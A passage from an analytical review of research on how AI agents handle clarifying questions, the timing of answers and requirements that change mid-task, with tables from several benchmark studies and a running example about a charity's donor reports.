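None of these changes is statistically significant by the usual test, although the gains for GPT-5.6 come close. Each pairing also used new conversations, so some of the differences may come from the conversations rather than the model that wrote the Lean. Allowing more questions brought no clear benefit, even though Sonnet asked roughly seven questions per task instead of fewer than three.

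Individual tasks show that questions can do harm even when every answer is correct. In one task, the specification written without questions required the output to be exactly the filtered input list. After the questions, GPT-5.6 replaced this requirement with looser conditions on which items appeared and in what order, and these accepted wrong outputs. For example, if a program should keep the even numbers from the list 2, 2, 3, the correct output is 2, 2. The looser conditions would also accept a single 2, because it includes every even value and keeps the original order.

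When Sonnet 4.6 wrote the Lean itself, asking up to three questions reduced the number of specifications that compiled, meaning Lean accepted them as valid code, from 162 to 147. Of those that compiled, the share that were correct rose from 70% to 74%. The answers may have helped the model understand the tasks, but the added detail may have made the Lean harder to write.

The questions did help in other cases. One task asked for the average of two whole numbers, and the original specification allowed the average of 1 and 0 to be 1. A question about rounding fixed this. But the simulated developer was much more helpful than most requesters could be. In one conversation, it told the agent that the condition on the output had five parts and listed them.

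The same thing could go wrong at the charity if the manager correctly answered that the year runs from April to March, but the agent then wrote a date filter that left out 31 March. An agent therefore needs to test how it has used an answer, as well as ask the question.

### How real people answer

In *ClarifyCoder* (2025), Wu, Khaku and colleagues trained models to ask questions before writing code and explicitly assumed that the answers would be correct. Studies of online shopping suggest that this assumption is optimistic. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), Zou, Kanoulas and Liu had people read a product description, then hid it and asked them questions about the product, which they could answer with "yes", "no" or "not sure". One version of the system corrected people's mistakes before choosing its next question, while the other used their answers as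 given. *Learning to Ask* (2024) and *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020) report similar studies.

| Study | People | Average questions answered per product | Right | Not sure | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, mistakes corrected | 53 | 11.4 | 73.1% | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, mistakes left in | 48 | 21 | 78.3% | 9.5% | 12.2% |
| *Learning to Ask* | 26 | 9 | 77% | 11% | 12% |
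| *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* | 21 | 15 | 95% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

If 12% of answers are wrong and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 32% in three answers and 47% in five. The charity's manager should know her charity better than these people knew a product they had just read about, so she may make fewer mistakes. But an agent can't rely on her to notice the ones she makes. In the version with corrected mistakes, 98% of people said the questions were easy. They took about as long over wrong answers as over right ones, and slowed down only when they were unsure.

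These people also tolerated more questions than a busy requester might, since they were paid and each answer took them about seven seconds. Even so, 34% gave tiredness as their reason for stopping when the system used their mistakes, compared with 14% when it corrected the mistakes. Participants in *Learning to Ask* said they were willing to answer six questions on average.

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), a shopping benchmark, measures this burden by how much patience a simulated shopper loses. A rejected purchase uses up twice as much patience as a question. A question that is certain to prevent a rejection is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of rejection is above 50%. In the earlier example of the charity's reporting year, the threshold was about 8% because a wrong guess was twelve times as burdensome as a question.

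Answering questions can also make people less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people make everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment, with an AI assistant. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions for each decision. Everyone received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task.

The people who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones. They accepted errors more often in the parts of a decision that the assistant had asked about. For example, an assistant might ask whether someone wants to install a smart lock themselves, follow that preference, and still miss the installation deadline. People may have been right to accept some of the additional recommendations,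 because these took account of their answers, but some recommendations still broke requirements.

This is a problem for anyone who plans to combine questions with checkpoints. If the agent has asked the charity's manager about the reporting year, she may check the dates in the draft less closely.

### Preferences that a question cannot reach

HiL-Bench requires each blocker to have a single, unambiguous answer, so it excludes anything the requester has not yet decided. The other coding experiments have the same limit because their simulated users also start with a complete goal.

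Kim and colleagues simulated users who had not yet formed their preferences. With these users, a model that other researchers had trained mainly to ask clarifying questions did worse than the models trained to help people discover what they want.

When a requester can't answer a question, the agent at least learns that something is undecided. The charity's manager would have given a clear answer, "by date", when asked how to arrange the gifts, so the agent would have had no sign that seeing a draft might change her mind.

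## Experiments on when an answer reaches the agent

A question tends to be less useful the later an agent asks it. To measure how quickly its usefulness declines, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, 2026) removed a detail from a task, let the agent start, and then supplied the detail at a fixed point in the run rather than relying on the agent to ask at the right time.

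### A model of commitment

Gulati and colleagues sort missing details into four kinds: goals (what to deliver, including its format), inputs (where the data is), constraints (rules such as a date range) and context. They expected an answer to lose value as more of the agent's work came to depend on the missing detail. They define commitment, C(t), as the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the detail. If V(0) is what the answer would have been worth at the start, its value at time t has an upper limit:

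V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

Suppose telling the charity's agent the reporting year at the start would raise its chance of success from 40% to 90%, so V(0) is 50 points. The agent spends its first eight actions reading and cleaning the spreadsheet, which it would have to do for either year, so C is still 0 and the answer is still worth up to 50 points. By action 24, the agent has spent 16 actions on totals, headings and tests for the calendar year. C is now 16/24, so the answer is worth at most 50 × 8/24, or about 17 points.

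This limit assumes that the agent can't undo its work. That is true of sent emails, but an agent can recalculate totals in seconds, so even a late answer could keep most of its value there. C also counts only the actions taken so far, so it reaches 100% immediately if the first action depends on the missing detail, even if 39 actions remain. The share of the whole job would be a better measure.

Using the model, the researchers predicted that answers about goals and context would lose value quickly and that answers about inputs would lose it gradually. They also thought a constraint arriving late might do harm, because the agent would have to reconcile it with finished work.

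### Supplying the answer at five points

The experiment used 84 underspecified tasks from three collections: MCP-Atlas (short jobs using online tools), TheAgentCompany (office work at a simulated company) and SWE-Bench Pro (issues in real software). Each agent first did the task with the full request. In later runs, the missing detail arrived at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the average length of those first runs, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." In other runs it never arrived. The agents could not ask questions.

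With three tries per condition and up to four models, there were more than 6,000 runs. The table gives the share of task-and-model pairs that succeeded at least once in three tries.

| Missing detail | Full request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
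| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |

On MCP-Atlas, agents that got an early answer about the goal did nearly as well as agents given a full request. The gain over no answer was 38 points when the answer came 10% of the way through a run, 10 points at 30% and 4 points at 50%. Runs took only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first or second action.

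Success fell more slowly when the missing detail was an input. The researchers explain that agents can often find inputs themselves, for example by searching a database for the table of customer records. But an early answer about an input had raised success by only 13 points, and an answer at 30% still raised it by 3. That is about a quarter of the early gain, the same share as for goals, so these figures give little support to the idea that answers about inputs keep their value longer.

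The abstract makes stronger claims than the table supports. It says goal answers lose "nearly all value after 10% of execution", but about a quarter of the gain remained on MCP-Atlas when the answer arrived at 30%, and far more remained on SWE-Bench Pro. It also says any answer arriving after the midpoint is worse than none, but on SWE-Bench Pro, answers arriving at 90% still beat no answer. On MCP-Atlas, late goal answers scored only one point below no answer. The input answer at 90% scored eight points below, a difference of about two pairs out of 28.

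Late answers still helped on SWE-Bench Pro, possibly because code is easy to rewrite. But the agent needed only one action for some of these tasks when given the full request. For those tasks, all five messages arrived after the first action, even the ones counted as late, which makes the decline look gentler than it should.

The samples are also small. On MCP-Atlas, 14 of 18 pairs succeeded when an answer about the goal arrived at 10%, and nine did when it arrived at 30%. These pairs reuse the same few tasks with different models. After correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers found a significant benefit only for goal and constraint answers that arrived by 30%, on tasks where the missing information usually caused failure. On TheAgentCompany, agents succeeded at most 29% of the time even with the full request, and timing made no clear difference.

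The models tended to have higher success rates on the same tasks, which the researchers take as evidence that timing effects depend mainly on the task and not the model. But the models agreed most closely on TheAgentCompany, where timing hardly mattered, so the agreement may only reflect that some tasks were harder than others.

A late answer can also waste work even if the agent succeeds. On SWE-Bench Pro, when the answer came at 10%, agents had taken an average of 0.7 actions that did not appear in the full-request run, compared with 10.4 when it came at 90%. The researchers treat these figures as an upper limit on waste because some of the extra exploration was useful.

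Studies of failed runs also suggest that early steps matter a lot. *Failure as a Process* (2026), as cited in *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), examined 1,184 failed attempts at command-line tasks. Half the runs had made their decisive error by step 7 and were beyond recovery by about step 12, but the first visible failure came only around step 16. In the 47 failed coding runs in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), the decisive step came at a median of 28% of the run, and the run became unrecoverable a median of six steps later. These figures cover errors of every kind and leave out runs that recovered from an early mistake. Still, a requester who waits for a visible failure before intervening may often be too late.

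### When agents choose to ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, with the first question coming halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The instructions warned all three models that the task might be missing critical information, so they might ask even less in ordinary use.

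Every task had a gap, though some gaps were harmless, and GPT-5.2 asked nothing in nearly half its sessions. The researchers still call its behaviour over-asking. GPT-5.2 succeeded less often than Claude (3% against 11%), so asking more did not guarantee better results.

They also conclude that the models asked about goals too late. On MCP-Atlas, an answer about goals that arrived 43% of the way through would have helped very little. But these sessions used tasks from TheAgentCompany, where the timing of such answers had made no clear difference.

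Some delay also makes sense, because Trinh and colleagues found that many gaps become apparent only once an agent starts exploring. This was least true of contradictions, which are often visible in the request itself, so an agent could ask about them immediately.

Newer models may ask better questions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. In telecom support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and scored 5.5 points higher than when it could not ask. GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9 points. This comparison does not measure whether the models asked at the right time.

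### What an interruption costs the person

The best moment for the agent to get an answer may be a bad time to interrupt the requester. In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey tested the timing of interruptions with 16 students who edited documents, summarised videos and searched the web. A full-screen pop-up sometimes interrupted them with a news story, and they had to choose a title for it. The researchers had predicted that the best moments to interrupt would fall between recognisable steps, such as after correcting a spelling mistake, and the worst would fall in the middle of a step.

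Annoyance was 56% higher at the predicted worst moments than at the best, and frustration was 49% higher. Participants rated the software as more respectful of their work when it interrupted them at the best moments. Timing had no significant effect on how long they took to do the main task or how quickly they returned to it, though the software recorded times only to the nearest second. This method would be hard for an agent to copy, because an experimenter watched each person's screen to time the pop-ups. The agent could instead leave a question for the manager to open when she reaches a break.

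Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008), in *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, had 48 people answer emails as a company's human resources manager. In two of the three rounds, a "supervisor" interrupted them about every two minutes. Not counting time spent on the interruptions, people finished in about 20.5 minutes when interrupted and 22.8 minutes when not. When interrupted, they made no more errors, but they wrote shorter emails and reported more stress (about 9.3 on a 20-point scale, compared with 6.9) and more frustration. Gulati and colleagues cite this study on the harm done by poorly timed interruptions, but it did not compare interruptions at better and worse moments.

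In *Single and Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Completion Time*, Conard and Marsh found the opposite with 110 undergraduates. Interruptions made the task take longer but did not affect stress. The effect on speed probably depends on the task. People can save time by writing a shorter email, but many other tasks can't be shortened.

The better-known figure of 23 minutes to recover from an interruption comes from office observations that Mark (2008) presented. People who returned to interrupted work on the same day did so after 23 minutes and 15 seconds on average. They worked on about two other things in between, so the figure doesn't measure how long they needed to regain concentration. At the charity manager's $48 an hour, adding 23 minutes to every checkpoint would raise the cost of each one by about $19, mostly for time she had spent on other work.

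Whether a question is worth asking also affects how tiring it is. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues showed two annotators pairs of conversations with equal numbers of questions. A language model had scored each question by whether the agent needed the answer and could get it only from the user. The annotators usually found the conversation with less valuable questions more tiring, while the length of the questions had little effect. However, the annotators were reading simulated conversations and did not answer the questions themselves.

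### Choosing the moment

Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that can search its records for a missing detail, ask a person, or get on with work that doesn't need the detail. In one of their examples, each period of delay costs 1, sending a question costs 1, the person's answer costs 1 and a search costs 0.1. The person is available half the time, and there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer. The expected total costs are:

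| Other work the agent can do | Search first, then ask if necessary | Ask first, and search if the person is busy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work should search first, because a search takes little effort and may make the question unnecessary. If the agent has other work, searching delays it, whereas after asking a question the agent can keep working until the person answers. Asking first is then slightly better overall, even though it raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. The charity's agent could therefore ask about the reporting year and write the page layout while it waits.

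Several agents working for one person also compete for that person's attention. In a test with four agents, the researchers compared two policies for asking questions, one that considered how each question delayed the other agents and one that did not. When the person was seldom available and searching was expensive, the first policy cost 11% less on average, but the test used only ten sets of tasks and the savings varied widely among them. The model assumes that agents never act on a guess, so it leaves out the work they would have to redo when a late answer proved a guess wrong.

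Other researchers train models to decide when to ask, but often this means only deciding whether to ask at all. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) describes training a model to ask about ambiguous queries but not clear ones. Without one part of the reward, the model asked less and failed more of its attempts, often because it wrote a question and then answered it itself. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a model for finding gaps without asking needless questions. The model got better at asking and solved more tasks, including in a domain it had not trained on, but the reward did not directly measure timing.

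Zhao and colleagues come closer to training models to intervene at the right moment. They trained small models to check each action a coding agent proposes and then allow it, send the agent back with advice, or pause for a human. During training, a larger model judged each action knowing what happened next, and the small models learned to predict those judgments without that information. On 100 tasks with important details missing, the best version raised an open model's success rate from 23% to 33%. For the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose only from 58% to 61%.

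Better-timed questions may explain only part of these gains. On 50 ordinary software tasks, where missing information was much less of a problem, the open model's success rate rose even more, from 30% to 44%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from correcting the agent's mistakes. The training examples of pauses came largely from real sessions in which an agent had asked the user something, so they don't show whether asking ten steps earlier would have saved more work. Supplying the same answer at several points, as Gulati and colleagues did, could provide training data on the effect of timing.

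## Experiments in which the user changes the request

In the experiments on timing, the late message supplied a missing detail, so it didn't contradict anything the agent had been told. When a user changes a request, the conversation contains two versions of a requirement, and the agent has to work from the newer one. Testing this requires conversations with many changes and a reliable way to check the final result.

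### Turning a fixed task into a changing one

The usual method starts with a test question that already has an automatic check and works backwards. Take a problem from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs 5 hours. A researcher can keep this as the final request and invent a history that leads to it:

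1. The user asks how long Jay needs to get 60 snowballs if he makes 30 an hour.
2. The user reveals that 2 melt every 15 minutes.
3. The user changes the 30 to 20.

The user's final request matches the original problem, so the original check still works. It also detects when a model follows an outdated requirement, because a model that keeps using the earlier value of 30 will answer about 2.7 hours. To test a withdrawn requirement, the researcher can have the user add a condition and later drop it. The script fixes every change in advance, so these experiments test whether an agent follows a change, but not whether its drafts lead the user to change the request.

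*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) used an earlier, simpler version of this method, in which the user revealed a request piece by piece but never replaced or withdrew anything. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores averaged 39% lower than when the whole request came in one message. The rewording explains little of this loss, because the models did about 95% as well as with the original wording when all the pieces came in a single message. The models often attempted an answer before they had all the pieces and then relied too heavily on it.

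### Six changes in one conversation

Tack and colleagues added replacements and task switches. Their full test made six changes over seven messages: two details revealed late, two replaced, and two switches to a related task. These are the results for GPT 5.5:

| Changes | Maths (GSM8K) | Database queries (BIRD-SQL) | Research questions (BrowseComp+) | Software issues (SWE-Bench Verified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
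| None | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Two details revealed late | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Two details replaced | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Two task switches | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All six | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Late details lowered maths scores much less than they had a year earlier, when GPT-4.1 fell from 91.7% to 70.7% in Laban's test. Replacing details also lowered GPT 5.5's scores only slightly. In maths and database queries, switches lowered scores more than any other kind of change. The length of the conversation can't explain this, because two changes of any kind took three messages. The models seem to lose track of what the user wants after a switch. When the researchers asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current request in the maths conversations, it scored 96% after two replacements but 82% after two switches.

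The software results are less certain. There were only 50 issues, so the fall from 86% to 80% is a difference of three.

Three other models, GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3, solved none of the software issues after six changes, although they had solved 56% to 84% of them from a single message. Tack and colleagues attribute this to agents running out of tool calls. An agent could make 100 calls per user message, and GPT 5.1 used fewer than 4% of its calls to run or edit code and the rest to look around the project. The researchers had raised the limit to 200 for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2, which reached 100 more readily, and DeepSeek then scored 76% with or without the changes. The scores of zero are therefore weak evidence about whether the other agents understood the changes.

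### Changes partway through web tasks

In a maths problem, a model can simply recalculate. On a website, an agent's earlier clicks and entries stay in place after the user changes the request. Zou and colleagues tested this in InterruptBench, which has three versions of each of 165 web tasks. The user adds, revises or retracts something when the agent has taken 60% of the actions it needed in an uninterrupted run. The researchers compared these runs with runs in which the agent never received the message but they still judged it by the final request. The results for Claude Opus 4.5, calculated from the paper's counts, are:

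| Change | Success without the message | Success with the message |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13% | 55% |
| Revision | 2% | 54% |
| Retraction | 30% | 52% |

The agent clearly used the messages. But these figures don't show how much worse it did because the messages came late, since no run gave it the full request at the start. FeatureLoop and SWE-INTERACT compare full and step-by-step requests more directly. The 30% also suggests a flaw in the test. Zou and colleagues intended every message to change the right answer, yet the agent often succeeded while still following a condition that the user would have withdrawn.

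In one task, the user asked an agent to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, then added that the journey should start at Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the "From" box and reported times for the wrong route. An agent can accept a new requirement in conversation but leave the old one in a form, a file or a calculation.

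Zou and colleagues also varied when the user interrupted. Opus's success rate rose from 47% when the message came a fifth of the way through to 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through. The researchers conclude that weaker models do worse with later interruptions. But their table lists identical results for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 on all five websites at three of the four interruption points, which looks like a copying error.

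*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on announced task switches in 315 simulated banking, airline and retail conversations. Recovering from a switch required only that the agent acknowledge the new goal and not hand the customer to a human. On newly written airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of switches, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than GPT-4o for completing the tasks (69.9% against 59.5%).

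In DynaRev, Zhang and colleagues tested newer models and judged both the agent's first actions after a change and its final result. When Claude Opus 5.5 responded suitably at first, it satisfied 68% of the changed requirements on average, compared with 63% when it didn't. So if the charity's agent replies "Understood, April to March", the manager still needs to check the dates in the reports.

### The same final request by different routes

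In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the history of a request matters when the agent sees all of it before starting work. They took five changes to real software and wrote several histories for each, all ending with the same requirements. The direct version stated the final requirements once. The others repeated them, split them across messages, replaced an old requirement or cancelled a temporary one. Every run began with a fresh copy of the same code, so no work based on an earlier request could affect the result.

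On average, the histories made almost no difference. Agents succeeded 78.8% of the time with the direct version and 78.7% with the others. The researchers looked at 100 cases in which an agent had succeeded with the direct version and completed a valid run with each of the other four. In 35 of these cases, the agent failed with at least one of the other four.

Wu and colleagues conclude that averages can hide an agent's sensitivity to how a request developed, but chance could produce much the same figure. An agent that failed at random 10% of the time, whatever the history, would fail at least one of four further attempts 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴). To rule this out, the researchers would need to give the same agents the direct version four more times and compare the results with the 35 cases. Simple repetition also caused more failures (19) than replacement (8) or cancellation (13), which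 would be odd if outdated requirements were the main problem.

### Outdated requirements or long conversations

Changing a request usually lengthens the conversation, and length alone might cause a model to make mistakes. IntentFlux, by Zhang and colleagues (a different group from DynaRev's), controls for this. It measures what they call "intent drift", in which outdated parts of a request still affect the result. Intent drift differs from goal drift because the user has changed the request.

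IntentFlux uses two kinds of outdated information. A "variant" is a plausible value that the user later replaces, such as the wrong programming language. A "decoy" is a plausible condition that the user later withdraws. The researchers kept a decoy only if obeying it would change the score, which avoids the flaw in InterruptBench's retractions. They varied the number of variants and decoys to make easy, medium and hard conversations, and none of these ended with a restatement of the final request. Eight models attempted 125 tasks, including code, maths, database queries and summaries. The table gives the share of tasks that earned full marks:

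| Model | One message | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 34% | 24% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58% | 37% | 38% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 38% | 32% | 26% |
| GLM 5.2 | 58% | 37% | 30% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 38% | 26% | 22% |
| HY3 | 59% | 33% | 30% | 20% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64% | 45% | 31% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59% | 29% | 24% | 23% |

The one-message scores are better than they look. A third of the tasks were summaries or descriptions of data, and Gemini did not earn full marks on any of these in any version, so its one-message score of 63% was close to the highest it could get from the remaining tasks. In hard conversations, every model earned full marks on fewer than half as many tasks as it did with one message.

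Harder conversations were also longer. In a larger set of 627 tasks, the average rose from 13 turns in the easy version to 37 in the hard one. For the control, the user gave the complete final request in the first message and then sent neutral messages confirming that nothing had changed. These conversations had as many turns as the changing ones and were of similar length. Qwen3.5-122B's average scores, which include partial credit, were:

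| Version | All 125 tasks | The 21 maths tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 0.778 | 0.952 |
| Same number of turns, no changes | 0.734 | 0.667 |
| With changes | 0.469 | 0.667 |

The extra turns alone lowered the overall score by 0.044, and the changing request lowered it by another 0.265, so length explains only a small part of the drop. In maths, however, the model did just as badly when the request didn't change. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model committing to an answer too early. Some of the fall in Tack's maths test might have the same cause, though those conversations were much shorter.

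The control doesn't show that outdated requirements caused the whole 0.265, because it differs from the changing conversations in two ways. In the control, no requirement is replaced or withdrawn, and the model gets every requirement at the start. Laban's group had already found that receiving a request in pieces hurts performance. A second control could reveal the true requirements one at a time, over the same number of turns, without variants or decoys.

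The models' mistakes also suggest more than one problem. After a withdrawal, the models often did leave the withdrawn item out of the final answer. After a replacement in tool-use tasks, a common mistake was to put the new value in the wrong place. Similarly, the charity's agent might apply the April-to-March year to the trustees' list when the manager had changed the year only for the reports.

### Keeping a list of active requirements

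Many agents shorten a long conversation by summarising it, but this didn't reliably help in IntentFlux. In the medium conversations, Qwen scored 0.367 without help, 0.354 with a rolling summary and 0.392 with a system that compacts the history in two stages. A summary can preserve both the old requirement and its replacement, leaving the model to work out which one applies.

Zhang and colleagues' own repair, StateForge, works this out before the model tries to solve the task:

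1. After each user message, a second model, called a tracker, updates a list of active requirements. It adds new items and deletes any that the user has replaced or withdrawn.
2. The tracker also deletes conclusions that rest on a deleted item. To make this possible, the list separates what the user stated from what the model inferred.
3. The system places the list between the earlier conversation and the user's latest message, so the model reads the current requirements shortly before it answers.
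4. The model works from the list. A final check compares the format of its answer with the user's instructions and can make it try again.

StateForge raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. The score was 0.549 when the researchers replaced the tracker's list with the true one, so the tracker's mistakes accounted for some of the remaining loss. A tracker less than a tenth the size of the main model did about as well as one equally large.

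These scores are comparable only within one experiment. In the length experiment, the same model scored 0.469 on conversations with changing requests without any help, slightly more than it scored here with StateForge.

It is also unclear whether the list itself caused the improvement. In a separate rerun, StateForge scored 0.428, while an ordinary recap with the same number of model calls and the same token budget scored 0.441. The difference is well within chance. Any careful restatement just before the answer may work about as well.

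Restating the request also helped in more realistic work. In 100 simulated jobs such as deliveries and travel bookings, Qwen scored 0.697 with one clear request and 0.594 when the request changed. It scored 0.720 if the user restated the whole final request at the end. The gain was in partial credit, since Qwen fully completed 19% of jobs in all three versions.

DynaRev tested a similar fix on web tasks. Whenever the user changed the request, the researchers rewrote everything asked so far as one up-to-date instruction. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score rose from 0.647 to 0.718, and it needed about 45 actions instead of 50. When the agent also had to start again with a cleared history and a fresh browser, its score fell to 0.525. For web tasks like these, it seems better to rewrite the request and let the agent keep the work it has already done.

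### The charity's list

By the time the charity's manager asks for thank-you emails, she has made five changes to the donor reports. A tracker that followed them correctly would have these active requirements:

- g1′: one report per donor, listing the gifts received and their total
- g2′: the reports cover April to March
- g4: a summary list of donors for the trustees
- g5: no anonymous donors named in that list
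- g6: gifts grouped by project

The postal address (g3) is gone, along with the old versions of g1 and g2. The tracker then has to go through the agent's conclusions:

| Conclusion | Rests on | What the tracker does |
|---|---|---|
| The last gift in a report should fall in December. | The calendar year (g2) | Deletes it |
| Skip the forty donors with no address. | The postal address (g3) | Deletes it |
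| A donor's total is the sum of all their rows. | The first version of g1 | Deletes it |
| The column headed "wishes to remain anonymous" shows whose names to leave out. | The anonymity rule (g5) | Keeps it |

Deleting only the requirements could easily leave the second conclusion in place, because it doesn't mention how the reports will be sent.

StateForge corrects only the list that the model reads, so the December test would still be in the project folder and the forty reports would still be missing, much as the old starting point stayed in the "From" box. When the tracker deletes an item, the agent should also search its files for work that depended on that item. None of these experiments tested such a search.

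The thank-you emails need a new list that carries over only some of these items. Task switches were the hardest change for GPT 5.5 in two of Tack's four tests, so the agent should show the manager this list before it writes any emails.

### What a correct list doesn't fix

Three of the studies gave the model an accurate statement of the current request but kept the old conversation. In each, the model recovered only part of what it had lost.

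| Study and model | One message | Changing or gradual request | With the current request restated | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o, four kinds of task | 93.0% | 59.1% | 76.6% | 52% |
| Tack and colleagues, GPT 5.5, database queries with task switches | 80% | 65% | 75% | 67% |
| Zhang and colleagues (IntentFlux), Qwen3.5-122B, medium conversations | 0.778 | 0.367 | 0.549 | 44% |

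In IntentFlux, the model scored 0.778 without the old conversation and 0.549 with it, although the final requirements were the same. The old conversation was the main difference, so something in it must have lowered the score. The cause could have been the user's outdated messages or the model's own earlier answers. Laban's group found that models rely too much on their earlier answers.

Giving the list to a model that hasn't seen the conversation should work for a self-contained question, but an agent partway through a job also needs what it has learned so far. In DynaRev, rewriting the request helped much less when the researchers also cleared the history and left the browser as it was, raising the score only to 0.663. Researchers could find out which part of the history hurts performance by removing only the user's outdated messages in some runs and only the model's earlier answers in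 others.

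## Direct comparisons of full specification with step-by-step work

If changing a request partway through lowers an agent's success, a requester might do better to state everything at the start. Three experiments from 2026 compared giving an agent all the requirements at once with giving them in steps, and their results conflict. In all three, the researchers fixed the final requirements before the agent began, so the experiments test only late disclosure. They can't show what happens when a requester forms a requirement after seeing a result.

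### Three experiments

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, built FeatureLoop, a set of 61 jobs that add features to existing programs. One job extends the drawing program Excalidraw in six stages. The first adds a menu, the second creates a new shape joined to an old one by an arrow, the third makes the arrow reroute when someone drags a shape, and the last three add further features. Automatic tests check each new feature along with everything requested earlier. Twelve models did every job in three ways:

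- Full: the agent receives all the requirements at once and works in a single session.
- Staged: the agent receives one stage at a time and responds once to each.
- Staged with failure reports: after each response, another model describes up to two problems that the tests found, and the agent can revise its work twice before the next stage.

Success rose from 40.3% with the full request to 51.6% with staged requests and 64.1% with failure reports.

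*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite on 75 tasks from three existing collections. Agents received either complete instructions or a short, vague request from a simulated user. This user approved almost any plan, then read the agent's code and raised one requirement at a time. GPT 5.5 solved 48.0% of the tasks with complete instructions and 24.7% with the simulated user, while Opus 4.8 fell from 50.7% to 26.7%. The other three models also did worse with the simulated user, though Sonnet 4.6 dropped by less than three percentage points.

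Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, adapted 100 jobs from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Clients had paid at least $4,000 for each original job. The agent started with an incomplete request, and a simulated client knew the rest. Two models tried the jobs under four conditions:

| What the agent could learn | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the client | 6% | 5% |
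| Answers to questions asked while coding | 26% | 13% |
| Answers to questions asked before coding | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements at the start | 75% | 71% |

Both are inexpensive models. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested with questions before coding, completed 67% of the jobs.

The step-by-step conditions differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

| | Feng and colleagues | Raghavendra and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
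|---|---|---|---|
| Opening request | The first stage, described clearly | A vague outline of the whole job | An incomplete request for the whole product |
| How the rest arrives | The requester sends every stage in order | The user raises points after reading the code | The agent has to ask |
| What ends the exchange | The last stage | The agent submits its work | The agent stops asking or submits its work |
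| Reports from the tests | In one of the two staged versions | No | No |

The choice of models can't fully explain the conflicting results, because they also conflict for a single model. GLM-5.3 Flash gained 13 points from staged requests in FeatureLoop, but in SWE-Clar it scored 26 points lower when it asked questions while coding than when it asked them beforehand.

### Extra attempts and computation

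FeatureLoop's jobs had 3.4 stages on average, so an agent given its request in stages had several chances to return to its work. It also used an average of 12.1 million tokens per run, compared with 6.9 million for an agent given the full request. Some of the benefit of staging may come from this extra work. Feng and colleagues could test this by giving agents the full request and then the same number of extra turns, asking them only to check their work.

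More computation alone doesn't seem to be enough to improve results. With staged requests, Grok 4.6 used 19% more tokens and GPT-6 Astra used more than five times as many, yet each gained 9.8 points. In SWE-INTERACT, GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 used more than twice as many tokens and solved about half as many tasks when the user revealed the requirements gradually.

The extra success in FeatureLoop also took more tokens. Including the tokens used in failed runs, each successful job took 17.0 million tokens with a full request, 23.4 million with staged requests and 27.8 million with failure reports.

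### Failure reports and incomplete repairs

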